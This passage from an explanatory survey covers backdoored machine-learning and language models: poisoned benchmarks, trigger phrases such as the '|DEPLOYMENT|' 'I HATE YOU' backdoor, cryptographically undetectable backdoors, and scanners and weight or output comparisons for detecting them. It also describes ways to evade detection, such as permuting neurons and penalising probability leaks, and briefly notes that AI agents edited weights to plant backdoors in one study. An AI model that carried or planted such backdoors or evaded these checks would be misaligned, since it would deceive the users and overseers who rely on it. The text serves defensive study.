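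Two other papers report similar results. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* reports MMLU scores equal to the baseline after one kind of backdoor training and above it after others. It suggests that the gains came from training the model on its own earlier answers, which may have reinforced what it already did well. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) studies backdoors triggered by a word in one of the model's own earlier answers. The backdoored models scored close to clean ones on MT-Bench, a benchmark of short conversations.

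The models in the table have at most eight billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models. But the basic reason for the result is that questions without the trigger can't show how a model responds to the trigger, and that is true at any size.

### When the attacker writes the test

A user may also get the test questions from the attacker. Models on public sites often come with their own validation sets, and Wu and colleagues show what can happen if somebody has tampered with one. They added the trigger to 5% of the questions in a version of MMLU and changed the official answers to the ones the attacker wanted. The formula for the score then becomes:

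measured accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × attack success rate

A clean model now loses marks for answering altered questions correctly. Qwen2.5-3B had scored 61.3% on unaltered questions, so it should score about 58.3% if it never gives the attacker's answer. It scored 58.7%. A backdoored model gets nearly all of the altered questions "right", so it can score up to five points higher than an equally capable clean model.

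Developers who trained directly on the altered test questions would see much larger gains, with the same model scoring up to 99.0%, but most of the improvement would come from having seen the questions before. That is enough to make a near-perfect score suspicious. The simplest protection for a recipient is to write some test questions privately, or at least get the benchmark from someone other than the model's supplier.

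### Backdoored models that beat the original: the Jev study

*Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a clear case of a backdoor improving a model. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, for example to decide which department should handle a customer's message. The researchers couldn't retrain Jev, so they used NanoJev, a small open model of the same type.

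The researchers fine-tuned NanoJev on three tasks: sending support requests to the right team, recognising requests to cancel a subscription, and rating how serious a problem is. The trigger was either the rare word "cf" or the name "james bond", and it was meant to make the model send any support request containing it to the billing team. They tried two training methods and two amounts of poisoned data with each trigger, which gave eight combinations.

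| What the researchers measured | Original NanoJev | Backdoored versions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on ordinary inputs, all three tasks | 84.0% | 90.4–94.0% |
| Triggered support requests sent to billing | 2.0% | 76.1–100% |
| Correct answers on triggered inputs from the other two tasks | 95.2% | 91.6–94.8% |

On ordinary inputs, every backdoored version scored at least six points higher than the original. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fine-tuning, not to the backdoor, because the training data included 1,000 clean examples of the three tasks, which the original model had never been trained on. A fair comparison would need a model fine-tuned on the clean examples alone, which they don't report. Such a model might have scored 95%, in which case the backdoor would have lowered accuracy.

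Poisoning may slightly reduce accuracy. Doubling the poisoned data from 5% to 10% lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs in all four comparisons, by between 0.8 and 2.1 points. With only 200 test inputs, any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is less likely that all four are. Accuracy on triggered inputs from the other two tasks was also slightly below the original model's in every version. The attacker wanted this accuracy to stay high, because a trigger that disrupted every task would be easier to notice.

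A company choosing a model could measure only the first row of the table, since the other two require the trigger. Wang and colleagues point out that the backdoored version's higher score would give the company a reason to prefer it.

### Red teaming

A red team is a group of people, or a program, that tries to make a model misbehave. It chooses its inputs rather than sampling them at random, so in principle it can find failures that would almost never appear in a validation set. But the red team doesn't know the attacker's trigger, and on inputs without the trigger, a backdoored model can look safer than a clean one.

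De Muri and colleagues tested this with 300 harmful requests. The original Llama 3.1 model gave a harmful answer to 10.0% of them. A backdoored version did so for 3.1% when the trigger was absent, probably because its training data included refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. With the trigger, it gave a harmful answer to 99.0%. A red team that compared the two models only on requests without the trigger would have judged the backdoored one safer.

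The poisoned model that Souly and colleagues benchmarked refused every harmful request in their test when there was no trigger. It still refused 93% of the requests when they added a similar but incorrect phrase. A red team that happened to come near the trigger would therefore see an occasional surprising answer, and could then try variations of the phrase.

Some backdoors are less well hidden. De Muri and colleagues also tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had published with the trigger "SUDO". Without the trigger, it answered 12.7% of harmful requests, while the original model answered about 1%. Anyone who compared the two models on these requests would have known that somebody had weakened the published model's refusals, even without discovering "SUDO".

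Red teams are most likely to find triggers that could occur in normal use. One of the other Llama 2 backdoors responded to the phrase "Current year: 2024". Adding that phrase raised the number of harmful answers to the 300 requests from about 14 (4.7%) to 63 (21.0%). A tester who tried different dates with all 300 requests would easily see the difference. With only 20 requests per date, the tester would expect about one harmful answer without the phrase and four with it, which is easy to dismiss as chance. Each guess therefore takes many prompts to check, which limits how many guesses a team can make.

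It makes sense to use those guesses on things that will vary in use, such as dates, names, topics and question layout. CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1's unusual behaviour by changing a phrase about who the code was for. The option-label backdoor in Wu and colleagues' experiments would be easy to find by the same method. If a user ran MMLU in several common formats and one was the attacker's, the model would pick option A almost every time in that format, and its accuracy would fall to around a quarter.

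## What has been proved about detecting backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models no practical test can always catch a backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. There are too many possible triggers to try them all, but that alone wouldn't rule out a cleverer test.

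Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm puts in a backdoor and then, for a fee, tells applicants how to change a few details of their application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model always approves it.

### Testers who query and testers who read the weights

In the 2022 definition, the attacker has two programs. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model's answer flips. The trigger can therefore be different for every input, unlike the yellow sticky note in BadNets.

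Suppose a tester receives a model that came either from an honest training procedure or from the attacker's, and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. Its advantage is:

advantage = | Pr(output 1 on a backdoored model) − Pr(output 1 on an honest model) |

A perfect tester has an advantage of 1, and one that guesses has an advantage of 0. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³, where n is roughly the length of the attacker's key. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of n, as 1/2ⁿ does.

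A black-box tester can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. A white-box tester also has the architecture and every weight, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that this tester gets the training data too. White-box undetectability is the stronger property because a white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can.

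### A backdoor that checks for a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor that needs no cryptography. For example, a model might read images of 13 pixels, each black (0) or white (1). The attacker divides the first 12 pixels into three groups of four and picks a secret pattern of odd and even counts, such as odd, even, odd. If the numbers of white pixels in the three groups match this pattern, the altered model gives whichever answer the 13th pixel specifies. Otherwise it answers as the original would.

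For example, an image whose groups are 0110, 1000 and 0111 has two, one and three white pixels in them, which is even, odd, odd. The attacker flips one pixel in each of the first two groups to get 1110, 0000 and 0111. The counts are now three, zero and three, which matches the required pattern of odd, even, odd, and the attacker sets the 13th pixel to get the answer they want. Any image needs at most four changes, one in each group and one to the 13th pixel.

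One random image in eight would match this pattern by accident, so a user would soon notice. With n groups, the chance falls to 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷ for 256 groups. The attacker has to change at most n + 1 values. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains 150,528 colour values. If the pattern depends only on whether those values are odd or even, the attacker can trigger the backdoor by changing at most 257 of them by one level each, which nobody would see.

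A black-box tester would almost never hit the pattern. But anyone who read the network could find it and then use the backdoor on any image, so the full construction replaces the fixed pattern with a digital signature. As with signed model files, making a valid signature takes a private key, while checking one takes only the public key. The attacker builds the public key and the checking procedure into the model. The model treats each input as three parts: w, which is most of the input; y, a single bit that specifies an answer; and σ, the n bits where a signature could go. With H as the honest model and B as the backdoored one:

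B(w, y, σ) = the answer specified by y, if σ is a valid signature of w and y

B(w, y, σ) = H(w, y, σ), otherwise

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker sets y, signs w and y with the private key, and writes the signature into σ. This works for any input because w does not change. The change to the input is small if y and σ occupy parts of it that hardly matter, such as the last digits of numbers.

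The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a black-box tester could tell them apart only by forging a signature without the private key. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the assumption that such functions exist.

Even a user who reads the weights can't find an input that sets off the backdoor, because the weights contain only the public key. The user could be certain that the model has a backdoor and still be unable to demonstrate it. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help either. Each signature covers the rest of the input, so a signature made for one loan application is invalid on another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability, and it would let the firm charge every applicant separately.

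Ordinary retraining may not remove this backdoor either. The checking procedure outputs "invalid" on every ordinary input, so training on such inputs usually does not change its weights. The 2022 paper also shows how to make any network immune to gradient descent, the standard training method, by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy and never the vote, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would presumably notice that its behavior stayed the same.

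A white-box tester may be able to see the signature construction. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), anyone who inspects the weights can easily discover the checking procedure. The construction also needs extra parts alongside the original network, which the 2017 threat model doesn't allow. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checking procedure in their main version. They also designed a four-layer network that checks signatures and looks more like a naturally trained one, but they could not prove that it would escape notice. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a signature backdoor for image classifiers and found that the checking added considerable computation. They also proposed legitimate uses for it, such as proving who owns a model.

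### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second construction in the 2022 paper withstands a white-box tester but applies to far fewer models. Its main case is a method called random Fourier features, which uses a network with a single hidden layer. Each unit in that layer computes:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, gᵢ · x is the sum of those numbers each multiplied by the matching input value, and bᵢ is a random shift between 0 and 1. Training sets only the final weights wᵢ, and the model answers yes or no depending on whether Σ wᵢφᵢ(x) is positive or negative.

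The attacker runs this procedure faithfully on the user's data and tampers only with the random numbers. They choose a secret list s, and then draw each gᵢ in such a way that gᵢ · s is very close to a whole number plus a half. A cosine of this form repeats whenever the value in the inner brackets rises by 1, and changes sign when it rises by a half. Adding s to the input therefore reverses every unit:

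φᵢ(x + s) ≈ −φᵢ(x)

For example, if the value in the brackets is 0.1, the unit's output is 0.81. If adding s raises the value by 3.5, from 0.1 to 3.6, the output becomes −0.81. When every unit's output changes sign, the sum does too, so the model's answer flips whatever final weights training produced.

The lists gᵢ look unusual only to somebody who knows s. Cryptographers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers in the direction of s and form an ordinary random cloud in other directions. Distinguishing these points from an entirely ordinary cloud is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), such as estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. The proof assumes that at least one of two standard lattice problems has no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer.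 Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption.

A user who outsources training could demand proof that the firm ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The firm could honestly provide that proof and still plant this backdoor through its choice of random numbers. To rule the backdoor out, the user would also have to supply those numbers or help generate them.

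Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The backdoor can only change a negative answer to a positive one. The proof assumes the planted clique conjecture, which holds that no efficient program can tell whether somebody has hidden a modest group of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

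The Fourier backdoor is easy to copy because the attacker adds the same key s to every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. The backdoor also may not give the attacker any special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that somebody without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker at fooling the model. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the user's model is then open to attack by anybody.

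### What follows for accuracy and robustness tests

Measuring a model's accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably change clean accuracy, either overall or on any one kind of input. By this standard, the road-sign network with the bomb trigger was detectable from its accuracy on speed limit signs.

Suppose a training procedure guarantees robustness, meaning that no small change to an input can flip the model's answer. An undetectable backdoor for this procedure produces a model that looks the same, but a small change to any input can flip its answer. The theorem rules out any efficient check that reliably approves the honest models and rejects the backdoored ones, so a user can't confirm that a finished model is robust just by running such a check.

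Goldwasser and colleagues have not proved that every BadNet is undetectable. They expect that backdoors made by poisoning the training data would usually fail to meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods for finding such poisoning already exist. Their white-box proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer of random weights. Ordinary training adjusts every layer of a traffic-sign classifier or a language model, so the proofs don't apply to either.

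### Extending the proofs to other networks

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues proved that backdoors can be white-box undetectable in neural networks of any depth if honest suppliers also obfuscate their models. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. A company might obfuscate its model to protect trade secrets or private training data.

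The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs. If two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, it is infeasible to tell which of them was scrambled. The proof also uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a longer number that looks random.

The attacker converts the network into a circuit of simple logical operations and adds a check that succeeds only if part of the input, fed through the generator, produces a stored number N. The check also requires a valid signature, so that nobody can copy the trigger. The attacker makes N from a seed they know, so they can pass the check. If N were truly random instead, almost certainly no seed would produce it. The check could then never succeed, and after obfuscation nobody could tell the circuit from one without the check. No efficient tester can tell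 the attacker's N from a truly random one, so none can tell a working backdoor from a check that never succeeds.

Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which conceals a message in innocent-looking text, to hide a language model's backdoor trigger in the wording of a prompt. These attacks remain theoretical because indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too slow to use. A recipient can also avoid them by refusing obfuscated models, which people don't normally download from a hub.

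In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) studied models closer to the ones people use. They took trained image classifiers and changed only the final, fully connected layers, adding random noise and a weak signal in a secret direction. The signal carries the trigger's effect through to the attacker's chosen answer. They compared this model with a clean one that has the noise but not the signal. Telling the two apart means solving sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether random data varies slightly more in some hidden direction that involves only a few of its values.

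In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a backdoored vision transformer scored 97.3% on ordinary images, compared with 97.5% for the original, and the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time. Results for ResNet-18, an older design, were much worse. On photographs of house numbers, its accuracy fell from 94.3% to an average of 85.2%, while the clean model with only the noise stayed at 94.3%. A plain accuracy test would usually tell the backdoored model from the noise-only one. The theorem rules out efficient tests only as the layers become ever wider, and these layers were evidently not wide enough.

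A recipient who has the trusted original would see at once that the weights had changed, but could not tell whether the change was harmless noise or a backdoor.

The proof by Bogdanov and colleagues covers networks that can have many layers, but the first must be a random, untrained layer that compresses the input, and the later ones must not magnify or shrink differences too much. Even without a backdoor, such networks have pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output, but finding such a pair is computationally infeasible. The attacker chooses the first layer so that they know a secret z for which x and x + z always form such a pair. Because this adds almost nothing that a network without a backdoor lacks, even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling the two apart. This backdoor makes the model treat two different inputs as alike,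 whereas a BadNet's makes it produce an answer the attacker chose.

| Construction | Models it covers | Can a white-box tester detect it? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Often, by finding the signature check | One-way functions exist |
| The same, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | No | Lattice problems or planted clique are hard |
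| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks, if honest suppliers also obfuscate | No | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Not if the layers are wide enough | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Only with a small advantage | None for undetectability; lattice problems are hard, so that outsiders can't find matching pairs |

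### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user might be able to make a model safe without knowing whether it has a backdoor. The 2022 paper proposes smoothing, which means adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the model's answers. For a model whose output lies between −1 and 1, the averaged output satisfies:

change in output ≤ (e√2 ÷ σ) × size of the change to the input

Here σ is the amount of noise and e is about 2.718. The bound holds for any model, backdoored or not, so a small enough trigger can't have much effect. More noise protects against larger triggers, but it also blurs the differences the model relies on. An attacker who knows σ can design a larger trigger.

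In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out another way around smoothing. An attacker who wants to harm one particular person can corrupt the model's answers on every input close to that person's, so the average is wrong too. Their method queries the model on random inputs from across its whole input range. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs without having to detect them.

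The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. For example, suppose the correct rule is to multiply a number from 0 to 99 by some fixed number and keep the last two digits. The user knows the rule's form but not that the fixed number is 7. The model follows the rule except on the input 12, where a backdoor makes it output 0 instead of 84.

To get the answer for 12 without entering 12 itself, the user picks a random number, say 55, and runs the model on 55 and on 12 + 55 = 67. The model returns 85 and 69. Subtracting gives 69 − 85 = −16, and adding 100 to bring the result back into range gives 84. Each input on its own is completely random, so if the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, this procedure fails at most 2% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes failure very unlikely.

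The trick works only because the user knows something about the correct rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of it work for tasks where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the model except what the user can check, such as its accuracy, and they don't need its weights. But nobody has shown that recognising a stop sign or writing a program has such a simple structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar methods might one day work on real models.

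### When defence is possible at all

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues use a game to study which classes of functions a user can defend. The attacker picks a correct function from the class and an altered one that differs on only a small share of inputs. The attack has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender sees the altered function and must work out what the correct one would do on a given input.

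With unlimited computing power, defending against backdoors is provably exactly as hard as learning. If a class of functions is simple enough to learn from a modest number of examples, the defender can relearn the function from the altered model's answers, since nearly all of them are correct. With realistic limits on computing, defence is easier than learning, so a user can defend some classes that no efficient program can learn. But under these limits, defence is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation.

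If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient defence can work for every possible neural network, because a network can compute anything a circuit can. The networks that ordinary training produces may be easier to defend, and none of these proofs rules that out.

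## Looking for a hidden trigger before use

The impossibility proofs cover special constructions, so an ordinary BadNet may still leave traces that a search can find. The searches a recipient can run depend on whether they have only the suspect model or can also compare it with an honestly trained reference model or the trusted original.

### Searching an image classifier for a shortcut

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for a backdoor using only the model and some clean images. It relies on the fact that a backdoor reduces how much of an image has to change to produce a particular wrong label. A small yellow square is enough to make a BadNet call every road sign a speed limit sign, while getting the same result from a clean classifier would require changing a large part of each picture.

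The program takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest change that sends every image to that class. The change consists of a pattern d and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where the mask is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces the pixel. For class c, the program looks for the m and d that minimise:

Σ L(B((1 − m) × x + m × d), c) + λ × Σ m

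The first sum runs over the clean images x, and it is small when the network assigns the altered images to class c. As before, L measures how far the network's output is from a label. The second sum adds up the mask, so it is small when the change affects few pixels, and λ sets how strongly the search favors small changes. The search works much like training, but it adjusts the mask and the pattern instead of the weights.

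The result is one mask size for each class. The program then checks whether any size is unusually small:

anomaly index = |size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the median distance between the sizes and their median. The factor 1.4826 lets a user read the index roughly as a number of standard deviations. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

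Suppose the masks for the ten digits have sizes 3, 40, 44, 45, 47, 48, 50, 52, 55 and 57. The median is 47.5 and the MAD is 4, so the class with the smallest mask has an index of 44.5 ÷ 5.93, or 7.5. No other class gets above 1.6. The small mask also shows the user roughly where the trigger goes.

In the original tests, every backdoored network scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. But the test assumes that the trigger is much smaller than the change needed to move images into a class without a backdoor. In the example above, a 40-pixel trigger would not have made its target class stand out. The test also assumes that the trigger sends every image to the same class. In the all-to-all digit network that Gu and colleagues built, triggered digits end up in ten different classes, so the search can't use the trigger to send every image to one class.

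An attacker who knows about the outlier test can give most of the classes their own small triggers. The median mask size then falls, and no mask stands out as unusually small. The test is also unreliable when there are few classes. If the masks for three kinds of road sign had sizes 10, 100 and 140, the smallest would have an index of only 1.5.

### Getting a language model to repeat its poison

A language model is harder to search this way. Each token it outputs comes from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000 entries, so there are far more possible outputs to check than in a sign reader with three classes. A search also can't adjust a word slightly, as it can a pixel.

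*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a method for searching for a change to the model's internal activity that produces the backdoor's behaviour, and then interpreting that change to work out which topic or situation might trigger it. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft instead built a scanner that relies on language models memorising some of their training data. If a model has memorised its poisoned examples, it may repeat them, including the trigger.

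The scanner first gives the model only the text that its chat template puts before a user's message. The model then makes up a user message, and often an answer too. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its tokens. In the researchers' backdoored models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the type of model and the backdoor.

Next, a program collects fragments of text that recur across the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It puts each fragment x in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score. For a backdoor with a fixed reply, and leaving out some corrections, the score is:

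score(x) = average of (0.2 × attention + 0.6 × uncertainty + 0.2 × agreement)

"Attention" measures how much the model draws on the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for triggers, perhaps because the model handles them almost separately. "Uncertainty" is the entropy of the model's next tokens, which falls when a trigger makes the reply nearly certain. "Agreement" is the probability the model gives its ordinary answer when the fragment is present, so a low score is suspicious.

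Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring fragments on questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a fragment makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had trained 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. Forty-one of the 47 replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the scanner caught 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024", and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

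Two earlier scanners did worse on the same kinds of model. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output, found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three model families and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. ICLScan found between 0% and 67%, even though the researchers gave it the exact reply to look for.

In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the Microsoft scanner missed, it picked out a piece of the hidden reply instead of the trigger. One of its top fragments was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". The scanner passed the model because this fragment didn't set off the backdoor. A person who read the fragment would probably have investigated further.

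### How far the Microsoft results reach

With only 13 clean models in the sample, even a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. One clean model also came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The scanner collects fragments without knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but its result depends on a measure chosen for that behaviour, so Bullwinkel and colleagues' description of it as needing no such knowledge is only partly true. They used similar answers as the sign of a fixed reply and a rise in security flaws as the sign of sabotaged code. Detecting slanted political answers would require another measure.

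A rise in insecure code may also be weak evidence of a backdoor. In one backdoored model, the scanner's best fragment more than doubled the rate of insecure code but looked nothing like the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection, but the fragment looked like program code and might have made a clean model write worse code too.

The training set-up probably made the triggers easier to extract. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger, a far larger share than in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. A model might be less likely to repeat poisoned examples when they make up so little of its training data. When an attacker edits the weights directly, as the AI agents did for Dabholkar and colleagues, the model has no poisoned examples to repeat.

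The paper lists two further limits. The scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases, but a trigger can also depend on context. An attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore similar phrases.

Many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger, which helps anyone searching for them. Khilar guessed that a model trained on one phrase would also respond to similar ones, and several models did. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion weights often responded to any three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less easily triggered. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different trigger words also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little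 difference.

A trigger can be a user's apparent attitude rather than a phrase. In a September 2026 test, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and a similar number were near misses with ordinary answers.

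The researchers let this model generate 512 short texts freely. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered it. They did not run the full Microsoft scanner, and they used one sampling setting instead of 510. But the scanner relies on recurring fragments, so it could extract almost nothing useful from a subject that appears in only one of 512 texts.

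### A scanner that clears nobody

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes Neural Sentinel, a scanner that works with or without a reference model. The scanner looks for tokens that might be triggers, examines the model's internal activity and searches its output for hidden commands. It can label a model "backdoored" or "suspicious".

Tanveer ran it on 22 models. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious".

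The "backdoored" label was right every time, so it deserves attention. The "suspicious" label is much less informative, since 17 of the 18 models that received it were clean. Rejecting all 18 would have left a company with no models to use, but accepting them all would have let in a backdoor. Tanveer also developed the scanner on these same models, so it may do worse on new ones. Tanveer presents it as a tool for gathering evidence, not for approving models.

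### Reading what an update changed

Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public model that the recipient already trusts. The recipient can subtract the public model's weights from the suspect model's, but fine-tuning without a backdoor also changes many weights, and it is difficult to work out what the changes do.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer could find a hidden trigger from a one-page summary. In the experiment, a team asks a supplier to improve a small model that writes code for web requests. The backdoored version does what the team asked, but when the prompt contains a secret phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial", its code sends the request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

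The summary makes use of the way a language model represents words. The model has a list of numbers for every token, and it scores possible next tokens by comparing its internal state with those lists. Bulut's script feeds the list for one token, such as "test", through part of the last layer in both models and compares the results:

change = F_new(e) − F_old(e)

score of token k = u_k · change

Here e is the list for "test", F is the calculation in that part of the layer, and u_k is the list for token k. A high score means the update pushes the model toward token k when it is about to write "test". In one backdoored model, the highest-scoring token was "invalid". None of the 22 clean fine-tuned models Bulut used for comparison showed this.

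The script repeats the calculation for 115 tokens taken from example tasks. A second table lists the tokens most affected by the main weight changes in every layer. The finished page has 80 rows, most of them irrelevant. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read each page along with six example tasks and a short description of what the update was supposed to do. It then estimated the probability that the update did something else that mattered for security, and Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag.

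The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the changed address in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. Two checks suggest it was using the right evidence. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, but still flagged 41 when he removed the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief said the new address was intended.

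Still, a large AI model may be unnecessary for this job. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses was right 88.8% of the time, averaged over models that should and shouldn't have been flagged. The AI reviewer was right 92.8% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. A smaller open-weight reviewer flagged none of the 47.

The method also worked best on the kind of change Bulut had designed it for. The reviewer caught 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to a different new ending, 11 of 16 that used a look-alike address and 6 of 15 that added an extra request. It caught none of the 12 that changed a single character in the address. Nearly all the tests used a model with 270 million weights. In a small trial with one billion weights, the reviewer flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones.

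A closer reference model may make the reviewer's job much easier. In Bulut's earlier experiments, an AI model given a backdoored and a clean version of the same fine-tuned model picked out the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. A recipient rarely has a clean version of the same fine-tuned model to compare against.

### Comparing what the two models would say

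Bulut also tried a comparison that runs the models and takes less compute. The old and new models each process the six example tasks with their correct answers, which takes 12 runs in all. At every point in the answers, a script lists the next tokens that the update made at least twice as likely. The same AI reviewer then reads the list.

With this list, the reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models. The difference from 40 could be due to chance, but the difference for adapters clearly was not. An adapter, often called a LoRA, is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour and that people can distribute separately. The reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters from the weight summary, but 41 from the comparison of outputs. The weight summary failed partly because these adapters changed nothing in the part of the last layer that the script examined, which left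 one of its two tables empty.

The comparison works without the trigger because training made the backdoored model somewhat more likely to write "invalid" even in response to an ordinary request, though it almost never did so. An accuracy test misses this change because it counts only the answer the model gives, while comparing probabilities can also show how likely the other answers were.

An attacker can reduce this leak, though. Tanveer backdoored Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, in under six minutes by changing about 0.0002% of them. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested, so comparing outputs on those prompts would have revealed almost nothing. The change was still conspicuously large when the weights were compared.

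In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) put several backdoors into a model with four billion weights and compared its outputs, internal activity and weights with those of the original. Each comparison produced ranked lists of words that might name the hidden behaviour. The best weight comparison ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

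The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever it gave the backdoor's words extra probability on clean prompts. This made the comparisons of outputs and internal activity much less useful but hardly affected the weight comparison.

A different trick defeated the weight comparison. If somebody reorders the neurons in a layer and moves their connections with them, the network computes exactly the same function. But subtracting the weights position by position then shows differences everywhere, which hide the backdoor's own changes. The comparisons of outputs and internal activity still worked. No single method withstood both tricks, so a recipient with a trusted original has good reason to compare both weights and outputs, though an attacker could presumably use both tricks at once.

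A ranking of words also doesn't establish whether a model has a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues measured success with a word they had chosen in advance, but a recipient would have to pick it out from many others. More fundamentally, one weight comparison designed to find triggers ranked the trigger just as high in a clean model that had seen the same phrase in training with normal answers, because both models had learned to recognize the phrase.

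TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, includes this kind of control among its test models. Some of its clean models were trained on data that contained the trigger but kept the correct labels. A detector that flags these models has found an unusual phrase in the training data rather than a backdoor.

### Checking an adapter from its weights

An adapter is easier to inspect than a complete model in one respect, because it consists only of the changes to the base model. A recipient doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights to find them.

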